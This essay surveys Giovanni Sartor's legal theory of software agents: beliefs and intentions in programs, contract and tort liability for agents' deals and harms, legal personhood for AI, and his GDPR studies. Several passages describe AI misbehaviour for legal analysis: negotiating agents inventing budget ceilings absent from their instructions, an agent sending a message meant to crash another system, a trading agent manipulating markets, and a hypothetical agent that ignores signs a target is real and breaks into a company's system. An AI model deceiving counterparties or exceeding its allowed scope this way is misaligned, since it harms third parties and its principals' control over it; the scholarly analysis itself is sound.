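# Giovanni Sartor on AI agents, liability and EU regulation of artificial intelligence

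## Sartor's work and his account of beliefs and intentions in software

Giovanni Sartor (born 1959) is an Italian legal theorist who has worked on law and artificial intelligence since the 1980s. He took his doctorate in 1987 at the European University Institute in Florence, with a thesis on representing knowledge in legal applications of AI. He then worked at the EU's Court of Justice and Italy's National Research Council, and held a chair in Belfast from 1996 to 1999. The University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page lists him as full professor of the philosophy of law, while the European University Institute's page of the same name lists him as a part-time professor at both institutions, with a Florence contract until 2026. He led a European Research Council project, begun in 2019, to develop norms and software designs for programs that respond to law, according to CORDIS, the EU's research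 database. The European Parliament has commissioned studies from him on AI, data protection and consumers, probably because few lawyers know both the legislation and the programming.

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A tort is a civil wrong outside contract, such as carelessly injuring a stranger, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. EU legislation comes mainly as regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied in this way since 2018. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own legislation, so the details can differ between, for example, Italy and Germany.

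Sartor uses "software agent" to mean a program that carries out tasks for someone without that person reviewing each action. Today's AI agents fit this description. The program's user is the person or company it works for.

### A law that presupposes minds

Lawyers describe much of what people do in mental terms. A party to a contract intends to be bound, someone who makes a mistake has a false belief, a deceiver causes someone else to have a false belief, and a person who acts with malice intends the harm. In *Cognitive automata and the law*, Sartor (2009) asked what should happen to these notions when a program concludes the contract or causes the harm and no human has looked at the particular transaction. The article grew out of Sartor's 2006 working paper of the same name.

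Legislators could remove mental notions from the law, so that a contract would be just an exchange of certain messages. Sartor objects that people understand each other's conduct through beliefs and intentions, and that their sense of justice often depends on them. Legislators could instead keep the mental rules for humans and write a parallel set for machines in purely behavioural terms. That makes the law more complicated, and two buyers in the same situation could get different answers because one of them used software. Sartor proposes keeping the existing rules and interpreting "belief", "intention" and similar terms flexibly enough that they also apply to some programs.

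### Physical, design and intentional stances

To show that such a reading is possible, Sartor borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a thing will do. One of these, the physical stance, uses the laws of nature and the thing's physical condition. For example, a stone dropped from the tower of Pisa will be falling at about 5 metres per second after half a second, because gravity accelerates it at about 10 metres per second squared. Sartor applies the same calculation to his mobile phone and to himself.

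Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that a thing does what its maker built it to do. People who press the button on a lighter expect a spark, whether or not they understand piezoelectricity. If the designer made a mistake or a part has broken, the expectation fails, and they have to consider the components or the physics.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as rational. They work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

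Sartor's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a grandmaster plays against it. To predict its next move from physics, she would need to know the electrical state of every component. From the design stance, she knows only that IBM's engineers wanted a program that played well. Even a programmer who helped build such a system cannot run it in his head. But the grandmaster can assume, as she would with a human opponent, that Deep Blue is trying to win and will take any piece she leaves exposed, so she can avoid leaving one exposed.

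Sartor argues that users of software agents are in much the same position, and that the people who deal with those agents are in a worse one because they usually cannot see the code. People need not assume that an agent is fully rational. A user who knows its weak spots allows for them, as people do with colleagues.

He extends the stance to organisations, including those that combine people and software. In his example of an online business, the managers do not know the individual prices, the staff who set the prices do not know which customer bought what, and the software lacks the information behind the prices. A customer can still sensibly treat the business as one seller that knows what it is selling.

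The stance applies very widely, though. Sartor is willing to say that a plant producing toxins "knows" a parasite is attacking it, and he excludes only things such as the wind and the sea, which cannot adapt what they do to an objective. A test that a plant can pass will not help a court much. He adds that the stance becomes more useful as the range of behaviour a thing can select from widens, but that is a matter of degree, and a legal rule about intention usually requires a yes or no answer.

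### What counts as a belief or a goal

Sartor uses two draughts programs to illustrate two accounts of what it means to say that a program believes something. The programs make identical moves in every position, but one calculates each move by considering the opponent's possible replies, while the other looks it up in an enormous table covering every possible arrangement of the board. If beliefs and goals are just an observer's way of making sense of behaviour, anyone who ascribes them to the first program must also ascribe them to the second. If they are internal states, finding out whether either program has them requires examining how it works inside.

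For the internal reading he gives definitions. An internal state of a system is a belief that a certain situation exists when:

- the system enters that state because of situations of that kind, so that the state varies with the situation; and
- being in that state helps the system to behave as the situation requires.

A system has the goal of bringing about a result when it has an internal state such that:

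- while the state lasts, the system tends to bring about the result; and
- once the result is there, the system drops the state, or changes it so that it stops driving the behaviour.

Hunger meets the definition of a goal even in an organism without a brain, because a shortage of nutrients produces a biochemical state that triggers a search for food and ends when the organism eats. A shopping agent also has a goal if it keeps a description of some goods in its task queue, goes on trying to buy them, and deletes the entry after the purchase. Sartor then uses beliefs and goals to define deliberate action. A system produces a result deliberately when it has used its beliefs to select an action as a way of reaching that result. By this definition, an agent that sends a message in order to crash another computer has crashed it deliberately, which in Sartor's view affects what the agent's user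 must pay.

Sartor does not apply these definitions to the draughts programs, but they can distinguish the two even though no opponent could. The table program has to record the current position to look it up. That record varies with the board and leads to a suitable move, so the program has beliefs about the board. It is much harder to find a goal in it, since the table is the same after a win as before. The calculating program is a better candidate for having a goal, at least if it stores a target position until it reaches it.

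Sartor's own example is a web order. A buyer types a name into the form. The name entered tends to vary with who is ordering, and storing it allows the site to treat that person as the other party to the contract. Under the definition, the site therefore believes that the name belongs to whoever typed it, or to someone who authorised the order. A buyer who types a false name induces a false belief, which is deception, so courts could apply the ordinary rules on deception, at least by analogy. Sartor notes that jurists in most countries were reluctant to do this, and special legislation on computer fraud was needed.

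The word "tends" matters because if a state had to vary with its situation without exception, no belief could be false and nobody could deceive a website. How much mismatch to allow is an old problem in the philosophy of mind, and Sartor cites some of the literature without pursuing it. The computer-fraud statutes show that lawyers felt a gap in the law, but also that legislatures could fill it with rules written for machines, which is the duplication he wanted to avoid.

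Sartor argues that the law need not choose between interpreting a system's behavior and looking at its internal state. A system that behaves as if it had a belief usually does so because it has an internal state of the right kind, so the two approaches mostly agree. They also answer different questions that a court may want to ask, namely what the other party could take the program to believe and whether the program in fact believed it. Courts ask both questions about humans, and in contract disputes they often protect the party who relied on a reasonable reading of the other's conduct.

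This works as long as somebody can determine the system's internal states. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) repeat the definitions and ask how one would prove that an AI system had an intention. Some programs store beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so an investigator could in principle find the plan the program had selected. Inspecting a deep neural network may reveal nothing recognisable. Some systems can report on their own states, but a developer could build one that gives false reports. The remaining option is to presume intention from behaviour. Criminal courts presume that people intend the highly likely results of what they knowingly do, and Lagioia and Sartor suggest extending this presumption to machines. For neural networks, then, the internal reading largely depends on the external one.

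### Three objections

Sartor expected lawyers to resist his account of beliefs and intentions in software. One objection is that judges can observe only behaviour, so mental states cannot have legal effects and there is no point asking whether software has them. Sartor calls this inference a fallacy. Everyone, including psychologists, knows other minds only through behaviour, yet people often correctly infer what someone believes or wants. For example, a judge who hears that the accused bought a gun treats the purchase as a clue to an intention to kill.

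Sartor's reply succeeds as a general point about law. It is weakest for the making of contracts, where courts often look only at what the parties said and did. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Sartor concedes in a footnote that contract law gives the parties' mental states only limited weight. His reply is stronger for mistake and deceit, where a court may have to ask what somebody knew.

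Another objection, a moral one, is that crediting machines with beliefs puts them on a level with people. Sartor answers that a program's states can help determine its user's legal obligations even if the program has no rights or interests of its own. This answer is sound, and Gervais and Nay make the same distinction between a system's legal status and the attribution of its conduct to someone. Accepting it does not rule out giving programs a legal status as well. Lagioia and Sartor later discussed whether criminal law could place duties directly on AI systems, which would make those systems legal persons in a limited sense.

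The remaining objection is that lawyers have no business with theories of mind. Philosophers and psychologists have not agreed on one, and practitioners must be able to agree on a legal doctrine. Sartor replies that he is offering only "rather superficial considerations" that respect common sense, not a deep theory. This reply only partly succeeds. A judge can use the intentional stance as a working method without committing to a theory of mind, as chess players do. But definitions under which a website has beliefs are a philosophical position, and not obviously a common-sense one. Sartor also has to reject a rival position outright to keep these definitions.

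### Beliefs without consciousness

The American philosopher John Searle held a rival view, that all genuinely mental activity is conscious or could become so. If he is right, a program without consciousness has no beliefs, whatever its internal states do. Sartor rejects this view because it would force people to give up the intentional stance towards everything non-human, unless they broadened the word "conscious" until it meant very little.

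That is not a strong argument against Searle. It overstates what we would have to give up, since many people, including Searle, think that dogs are conscious. Searle could also let chess players go on talking as if the computer wanted their queen. Sartor has shown that Searle's usage would be inconvenient for lawyers, but it could still be correct.

Gervais and Nay have a better answer for legal purposes. Searle allowed that computers have derived intentionality, inherited from the people who design them. Gervais and Nay point out that the law has never required original intentionality, since the intentions courts attribute to companies are openly derivative too. A court can therefore accept Searle's whole theory and still ask what the shopping agent registered about the buyer.

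Sartor distinguishes having beliefs from being able to see oneself as a believer and try to live up to that picture. Humans can do the latter, and he thinks human organisations can too, but in 2009 he denied that animals and software agents could. He has continued to hold that a system can have intentions without this self-image or a sense of duty. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, describe a trading agent that manipulates markets on its own initiative but lacks what criminal responsibility requires.

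### The definitions applied to language models

In 2009 Sartor had in mind programs with task queues and databases, where one can point to the entry that serves as a goal. The agents of 2026 run on large language models, and their states are patterns in a neural network together with the text in the model's context window. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on such agents to test the signs from which courts infer intent, and these experiments also bear on Sartor's definitions.

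In one experiment, they told an agent to build a small web server with authentication, then sabotaged the work with missing software, refused file permissions, port conflicts and corrupted configuration files. Over fifty trials the agent never switched to a different objective. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and when it gave up it named the obstacle. It finished more often with all four kinds of failure active than in the mildest trials, apparently because small repairs were hopeless and it had to start again with a different approach. This is good evidence for half of Sartor's definition of a goal, the tendency towards a result. The experiment did not test the other half, that the state lapses once the result is achieved. It also covered only one task, and an AI coding tool, Claude Code, built and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human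 steering.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement. While negotiating, the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

Sartor's two readings diverge here. From the other negotiator's point of view, an agent that announces a ceiling believes there is one. Its instructions contained none, but the experiment recorded only what the agents wrote, so it can't show whether the agent knew this and lied. The same words could come from a model that represents the absence of a ceiling and conceals it, or from one that produces what negotiators usually write at that point, much as the draughts table produces a good move. Gervais and Nay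 cite research suggesting that some AI systems build internal representations that track features of the world and support planning, which is close to what Sartor's definition of belief requires. To apply that definition to the invented ceiling, a researcher would have to find a state inside the model that varies with whether a ceiling exists, and then check that altering the state alters the offer.

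## Who answers for a software agent's contracts and harms

### Cognitive delegation

A software agent can buy a thousand chairs overnight without anyone at its user's company knowing. Courts usually bind people to a contract because they intended to make it, or at least appeared to, but nobody at the company intended this particular purchase. Sartor rejects the view, which he attributes to the Italian jurist Finocchiaro, that the user is bound because they foresaw the purchase or should have. He rejects it because users cannot foresee everything an agent will do, and requiring them to try would defeat the purpose of having one.

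Sartor's own explanation is cognitive delegation, which means entrusting an agent with forming a decision, not only with transmitting one already made. The contract binds the user because he chose to rely on the agent's decisions and let others see that he was relying on them. He needs only a general intention to have the agent make certain kinds of contract in his name. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on a calculator also delegates some thinking, but she reads the result and adopts it, so a court can treat the calculator's error as her own. When no human reviews the contract, only the agent has beliefs about its details.

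Legislators had already reached a similar result without this theory. A 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts upholds contracts that no person reviewed. A model American statute, adopted by only two states, binds users even if no individual knew what the agent was doing. The UN working group refused to compare software agents with human sales agents, reasoning that a tool has no will of its own.

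Sartor agrees that some rules about sales agents do not carry over to software agents, since a human agent can be personally liable, but he thinks others do. Under Italian law, for example, a contract exists once the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. If a trading agent on a remote marketplace were only a messenger, it could not resell shares it had just bought until the acceptance had reached its user's computer. If it represents the user, the acceptance only has to reach the agent.

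### The gold ring

In Sartor's main example, a software agent sells old jewellery online and prices each piece by weight, age and material, using a database that an expert prepared. The database wrongly lists item 25, a gold ring, as silver with a gold coating. The agent offers the ring for 20 euros and a buyer accepts, although anyone looking at the photograph on the site can read "solid gold 18 K".

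If only the messages count, the offer and acceptance form a contract, and the buyer keeps the ring. If an agent can be mistaken, this one wrongly believed that the ring was silver and priced it accordingly, and the buyer could see the error. Legal systems generally let a human seller cancel a contract in that situation, so the agent's user can cancel too.

Sartor prefers the second outcome because a fixed link between messages and legal effects is easy to exploit. He imagines someone asking an agent to forward words that happen to amount to a contractual declaration. Sartor would find no contract if that person knows the agent is only forwarding the words. Language models have made this worry more realistic, because people can often get them to repeat a sentence.

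The user would still be bound by the sale if the buyer had no way of recognising the mistake, for example because the photograph was blurred. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a real case in which Air Canada's customer-service software offered a price the airline did not want to give, and the airline was held responsible. Under Sartor's rule, the airline would also be responsible, provided the passenger had no reason to suspect an error.

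A court also has to decide whose mistake matters, which for Sartor depends on who determined the term in question. The court asks whether the user was mistaken or deceived if the user fixed the term in advance, and asks the same about the agent if the agent worked it out. The agent set the price of the ring, so its belief about the metal counts. If the user had told it to sell item 25 for 20 euros, the court would consider what the user believed.

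This distinction helps less in deciding how much the user delegated. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would choose nearly every term of the resulting contracts. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether the instruction has unstated limits. Sartor would bind the user as long as the agent reasonably appears to be acting within its delegation, but when the instruction is this broad, the other party has very little basis for judging whether it is.

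Dahiyat (2020), in *Law and software agents*, criticises the view that agents are "mere communication tools" and wrongly cites Sartor's 2009 article as supporting that view. The article does contain the sentence Dahiyat relies on, that the user is bound by his choice to delegate and not by wanting the terms. Dahiyat then says that this view seems to deny agents any intentions. But Sartor explicitly rejects the idea that agents only transmit contracts, and his treatment of the ring depends on the agent having beliefs of its own.

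Two of Dahiyat's points do apply to Sartor, though. Dahiyat thinks it unfair to make users pay for everything their agents unforeseeably do, and Sartor does make them pay for any mistake that the other party could not have noticed. Dahiyat also observes that online merchants discount so heavily that buyers have little reason to suspect a low price. Without the photograph, 20 euros for a gold ring might look like a promotion. If the buyer is also using an agent, perhaps no human looked at the photograph, so the court would have to decide whether the buying agent should have read the hallmark.

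### Supervision, strict liability and the cheapest precaution

Many legal systems make the owner or keeper of a thing pay for damage it does. Sartor points out that different people may own different parts of a piece of software. One company may hold the patent, another may hold the copyright in the code, and somebody else may have compiled the database, while the user controls the combination. He thinks it is unfair to make users pay for damage caused by a bug in code they cannot read and their licence forbids them to change. French courts and some others have dealt with this by extending the keeper's liability to producers and designers. Elsewhere, lawyers can turn to product liability.

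One possible rule is that users pay for harm their agent causes only if they carelessly failed to supervise it. Sartor finds this too weak. Agents act in ways that users cannot foresee, so users will often have done nothing careless, and even when they have, the victim will struggle to prove it. In many cases nobody would pay, so everyone else on the internet would carry the risk and users would have little reason to be careful.

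Strict liability, a duty to pay even without fault, moves the loss from the victim to the software agent's user, who then faces unpredictable costs for events he could not control. To soften this, Sartor borrows a rule from the economic analysis of law that places liability on whoever could most cheaply have prevented the harm or insured against it. Depending on what went wrong, that may be the developer, the owner or the user. A court can also take the victim's own carelessness into account.

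Dahiyat proposes a similar rule for harm that an agent causes through its own learning, but only where the mistake is obvious and cheap to handle. For serious mistakes that nobody could easily spot, he suggests "collective responsibility", but doesn't say who would collect the money or from whom.

### "Price offered Euro 75"

None of this requires asking what the agent believed or wanted, but Sartor argues that some cases do. In one example, an agent sends another computer the message "price offered Euro 75", which triggers a fault in the receiving system and crashes it.

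If the agent was simply making an offer, the user owes nothing for the crash. The crash would not have happened without the message, but lawyers often count only an event's normal effects as its consequences, and a crash is not a normal effect of a price offer. Strict liability would not change this, because it removes the need to prove fault but not causation.

Now suppose the agent knew about the fault and sent the same message to crash the system. If the court ignores the agent's reasons, the user again owes nothing, and people could, without risking liability, build agents that hunt for weaknesses in other systems and exploit them with harmless-looking messages. Sartor concludes that the user should pay in this case but not in the earlier one.

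Sartor generalises this result into a rule that the user is liable for harm the agent intended or foresaw, and for harm it should have foreseen and avoided with the care the activity required. If the agent took that care, the user is liable only if strict liability would apply to the user doing the same thing himself.

Vicarious liability is a duty to pay for a wrong done by someone else. An employer, for example, must pay for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, whether or not the employer could have foreseen it. In Sartor's view, the analogy with software agents holds because the agent's cognitive states determine whether there was a wrong to pay for. The analogy does not make the agent a person or morally responsible.

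Dahiyat replies that an employee is a legal person who agreed to a contract, earns a wage and has assets, and that none of this is true of a software agent. These differences matter to an employer who wants to recover damages it has paid from the employee, since a user cannot recover anything from a program. They matter much less to the victim, whose claim is against the employer. A harder problem for the analogy is that employers do not normally pay for wrongs their employees commit on private business. A software agent has no private business, and Sartor does not say what the equivalent would be.

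Two of Sartor's claims are also in tension. He says that his rule fits the principle of holding liable whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost, because the user "could easily have constrained" the agent from doing malicious things. Yet he argued against a duty to supervise on the ground that users cannot control their agents. The claims are compatible only if one standing prohibition works and costs much less than watching each action. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

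Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about control, and also doubt that courts should apply agency law, the law on people who act for others, directly to AI agents. They regard these agents as "fundamentally software", which engineers can restrict through APIs (the interfaces programs use to request services from each other) and by training the underlying models. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and find that computer scientists have so far neglected one of its main concerns, the duty of loyalty.

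Much of this is compatible with Sartor, who asks who should pay once prevention has failed. But it weakens his assumption that the user should be liable for deliberate harm. If an interface restriction would have stopped the agent, the company that runs the interface may have been able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the user.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Desai and Riedl cite, pose a more direct challenge. They describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. If they are right, a court cannot separate the two crash cases by asking what the agent intended, but it could still ask whether the user took an unreasonable risk by releasing an agent that probes other systems for faults. Many of the users Sartor worries about would be liable under that test, though not one who had no reason to expect such behaviour.

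### A security exercise that reaches a real system

Sartor's test can be applied to a hypothetical case that is not his own. Suppose an AI developer tells its own agent to break into some simulated computers as a security exercise. A misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system. The agent gives little weight to signs that the system is real and carries on.

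The agent meant to break in, so the case differs from the innocent price offer. But if it believed that the target was simulated, it did not intend to harm anyone. The signs it overlooked suggest that it should have foreseen harm. If it noticed the risk and went ahead anyway, the case is closer to one of foreseen harm. Either way, under Sartor's rule, the developer, as the user, would owe compensation for any damage.

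A court would still need a standard of care, and Dahiyat rightly asks how anyone could determine what a "reasonable agent" would have done. In this case, the agent could plausibly be compared to a careful human security tester, who would stop and check on seeing signs that a target was real. But many things agents do have no such obvious human counterpart.

The developer might well owe the same compensation whatever the agent believed, because the misconfiguration could count as ordinary human carelessness. The test would matter more for a customer who had configured everything properly but whose agent still broke into somebody's system. Sartor's analogy with employment would make that customer pay. His rule about the cheapest precaution would probably make the developer pay, since it trained the model. In 2009 he expected the two approaches to hold the same party liable, but they often may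 not when an agent is built on another company's model.

### Legal personhood

If users should not bear all these losses, one proposal is to make the agent itself owe the money. The agent would then need legal personhood, the capacity to hold its own rights and duties, which companies have as well as humans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) warns that even well-trained lawyers confuse this technical sense of "person" with the everyday one.

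Sartor separates three capacities:

- having rights and duties of one's own;
- creating rights and duties for oneself through one's intentional actions;
- creating rights and duties for somebody else through one's intentional actions.

A software agent that buys chairs for a company needs only the capacity to create rights and duties for somebody else, which the user gives it by delegation. Legal personhood concerns the other two capacities. Dahiyat objects that an agent must first be a legal person, because existing law ties the capacity to contract to personhood. But the Roman slaves he discusses were not legal persons and could still create rights and duties for others, which suggests that personhood isn't required. His stronger argument is that slaves understood what they were doing, while it remains doubtful that software does.

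Sartor considers what personhood would add. A user could give the agent a fund of electronic money, and anyone dealing with the agent would first check how much was in the fund. In a limited version, creditors would claim against the fund and pursue the user only if it ran out. With full personhood, they could never pursue the user, who would risk only what he had put in.

Sartor sees several problems with giving a software agent legal personhood and its own fund. The agent has no address where it can be sued. It can vanish, split into modules or copy itself, so creditors may not know which copy owes them money. A user could also empty the fund, for instance by making a sham sale to the agent, and leave it bankrupt. Some of these problems could be fixed, since the bank holding the fund could supply the address and a digital signature could identify the agent's acts. But in 2009 Sartor thought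 personhood neither necessary nor advisable, because people could get most of the benefit by setting up a company that trades through software agents. The agents would act in the company's name, and creditors would have its capital, its address and the ordinary remedies against companies that do not pay.

Dahiyat rejects the view on contracts that he ascribes to Sartor, but he adopts this proposal for the more autonomous agents. He adds that such companies should have adequate capital and register their agents' digital signatures, so that people can check who stands behind an agent before dealing with it.

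### From the company to a limited legal status

Sartor later became more open to a special status. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) start from a case where a system causes a crash or a trading loss because of misleading data, although the system has no defect, its user takes every care and nobody is negligent. Strict liability may be too severe on the user, and imposing it on producers may discourage them from developing such systems. They also criticize the company solution, since a separate company for each of a growing number of agents could be expensive, inefficient and heavily taxed.

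Novelli and colleagues suggest "legal subjectivity" for AI systems rather than personhood. An entity has this status if it holds, or could acquire, at least one right or duty. Italian courts have used the idea for unborn children, awarding damages for injury to them without treating them as persons. For AI systems, a legislator could attach limited consequences to the status, such as a cap on the user's liability if the system meets safety and transparency standards. Novelli and colleagues think that general personhood would need legislation, because AI systems differ too much from existing legal persons for judges to extend personhood to them by analogy.

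They add that if users' liability were ever limited to the resources they had committed to an agent, the move to full personhood would be under way. Sartor had judged this arrangement, the agent's fund, inadvisable in 2009. It now appears as the possible end of a gradual process, though he and his co-authors do not say that legislators should go that far.

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor turn from what the law should be to what is likely to happen. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for the most autonomous robots, and 156 experts signed an open letter against it. The European Commission did not take up the idea, and EU legislation has since treated AI as a product. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor think courts are unlikely to confer personhood on their own. They cite Banteka's study of American cases on artificial entities, in which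 the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45%). But they think low-risk assistants might one day receive limited legal autonomy. The 2024 revision, which adds the legal theorist Gunther Teubner as a fourth author, acknowledges that some writers believe courts could confer personhood themselves.

In the earlier version, Novelli, Floridi, Sartor and Teubner predicted a quiet period in EU policy, partly because they saw no major technological shift coming soon. The agents of 2026 have made that premise out of date. In the 2025 article in the *Journal of Law and Society*, they describe long stable periods that end in rapid shifts when several conditions coincide, including AI becoming more capable and more widely sold. If they are right, the question could reopen fairly soon, although legal theory, existing legislation and precedent also have to align.

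The most serious objection to personhood is that it could shield the people who make AI systems from responsibility for them, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017. Novelli and colleagues take this seriously. Judges can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, and people accept the protection that companies give owners because it encourages them to invest together. But a joint enterprise of that kind is harder to identify behind an AI system.

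Sartor's worry about a user who empties the fund is a version of the same objection, but the objection also applies to honest users. An honest user could meet every technical standard and put 10,000 euros in the agent's fund, and the agent could still cause a million euros of damage. If liability is capped at the fund, the victim bears the other 990,000 euros. Compulsory insurance could cover the gap, but an insurer can cover the user or the developer just as easily, in which case the agent does not need to be a legal person.

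## His European Parliament studies on data protection and consumers

Data protection law applies when someone trains an AI system on personal data or uses the system to judge a person. This is earlier than the rules on contracts and compensation, which apply once a software agent has made a deal or caused harm. Sartor (2020) examined data protection law with Francesca Lagioia in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*. According to Kritikos (2020), the European Parliament's science and technology panel requested the study on a proposal from the Greek member Eva Kaili.

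The GDPR never mentions AI. Sartor and Lagioia concluded that the regulation needs no major changes to deal with AI, because courts and authorities can interpret its principles in ways that leave room for useful systems. But they found that it gives too little guidance to "controllers", the people and organisations that decide why and how to process personal data.

### Reuse, minimisation and re-identification

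Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in ways incompatible with that purpose. The principle is hard to reconcile with machine learning, because companies often discover new uses for data long after collecting them. Sartor and Lagioia stress that it allows reuse for compatible purposes. To judge compatibility, they use criteria from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018. These include how far the new purpose is from the old one, what people would expect, how the reuse could affect them and what safeguards the controller has adopted. Using someone's medical data in a model that sets their insurance premium, for example, would be incompatible.

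The GDPR presumes that reusing personal data for statistics is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, and Sartor and Lagioia rely on this to justify reusing such data in training sets. This is the weakest part of their reading, because the presumption suits market research much better than most commercial AI. Under a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of EU legislation, processing counts as statistical only if nobody uses the results to support decisions about particular people. A bank that trains a credit model intends to use it for such decisions.

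Data minimisation means limiting personal data to what the purpose requires. Sartor and Lagioia argue that a controller can sometimes comply by making data harder to link to a person, without collecting less. One method is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. The GDPR's article on research and statistics supports their argument, since it lists pseudonymisation as a way to respect minimisation. But another article requires controllers to limit the amount of data they collect, and replacing a name with a code does not reduce it.

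Coded or apparently anonymous data can often be traced back to people. In one case, a de-identified health record was traced to the governor of Massachusetts through his date of birth, postcode and gender. Sartor and Lagioia would treat re-identification as the creation of new personal data, so anyone who does it would need a legal basis and would have to inform the person. They do not want the mere possibility of re-identification to bring all such data under the minimisation rule.

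The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related question in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the shareholders and creditors that it might. The Court held that coded data can be personal for whoever has the key without being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Because the agency had the key, it was required to tell the shareholders and creditors that their comments might be passed on.

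This is consistent with Sartor and Lagioia's view that whether data are personal depends on the context. A recipient that could reasonably trace the authors holds personal data even if nobody has yet re-identified them.

### Training a model and profiling a person

Much of Sartor and Lagioia's case depends on separating the training of a model from profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about an individual. A small bail example they use to explain machine learning also shows this difference. A table lists the features of past defendants' cases and whether the judge granted bail. A learning algorithm turns the table into a decision tree. The tree first checks whether the offence was drug-related, and if so the answer is no bail. Otherwise it checks for a weapon and then for a previous record. It leaves out the type of injury because the other features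 are enough to account for every decision in the table.

So far, the algorithm has used the past defendants' data only to find a pattern. Suppose a court then applies the tree to a woman charged with a drug offence who had no weapon and has no record. Nobody in the table had this combination, but the tree still gives "no bail", because every drug case in the table ended that way. This is profiling, because the court has used the woman's data to reach a conclusion about her. Sartor and Lagioia would count that conclusion as new personal data, which she has a right to see and, to a limited extent, to correct.

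They are more permissive about training. One record among many thousands hardly changes a model, and the person whose record it is loses little if the company keeps the data secure. They therefore think a company can often train on personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", which the GDPR accepts in place of consent unless the person's own interests outweigh them. For profiling, they would have companies ask for consent and let people opt out.

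Sartor and Lagioia acknowledge that training can still harm people as a group. If patients contribute genetic data to a model that predicts disease, an insurer could use the model against anyone with similar genes. The GDPR protects identifiable individuals but gives the group no claim. The bail tree similarly applies past judges' severity about drugs to people who were not in its training data. A tree trained on what defendants did after their release would not copy the judges in this way.

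They also say that a trained model contains no personal data, because it only links features to outcomes. They infer that someone who has their data erased cannot also demand that the model be deleted. The bail tree contains no personal data, but large neural networks can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board refused to assume that models trained on personal data are anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, whether by extraction or through ordinary queries.

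The Board agreed that legitimate interests can justify training, but it gave weight to people's reasonable expectations, which Sartor and Lagioia had not considered a primary concern at the training stage. It added that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous. Training is therefore harder to separate from profiling for language models than for the simple classifiers in the 2020 study.

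### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Sartor and Lagioia read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, with broad exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. They also read "decision" broadly, so that assigning a credit score can be a decision if someone is likely to act on it. They warn that a human who is formally in charge may simply follow the system's suggestions because checking them would take too long.

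The Court of Justice took a very similar view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, since the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the lender would not have known how the score was produced.

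Sartor and Lagioia would also require automated inferences about people to be reasonable. They take their criteria from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt:

- the input data are an acceptable basis for judging people, which rules out sexual orientation, for example;
- the inferred information is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose;
- the data and the methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

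The controller would have to show that its inferences meet these criteria. The decision tree for bail would fail the reliability criterion, because it generalises from a handful of cases. More data could make it reliable, but people would still have to decide whether a drug charge alone is an acceptable reason to keep someone in jail.

Sartor and Lagioia admit that the GDPR does not clearly establish this duty. The nearest thing to it is a recital that calls for sound statistical methods and protection against discrimination. In *SCHUFA* the Court used that recital to describe the safeguards that national legislation must include when it permits automated decisions. This makes part of the duty binding in those cases, but it does not create a general right to reasonable inferences.

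### The right to an explanation

Controllers must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant explaining how a system works in general or why it reached a particular result. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret the legislation but creates no duties of its own.

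Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have individual decisions explained. The legislators had left that right out of the binding articles, and a company can describe the logic of its system before the system has decided anything. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé replied that year that the articles, taken together, create a right to "legibility", meaning information people can understand about how a system works and affects them. People can request this information after a decision, and they can hardly contest a result without knowing how it was reached.

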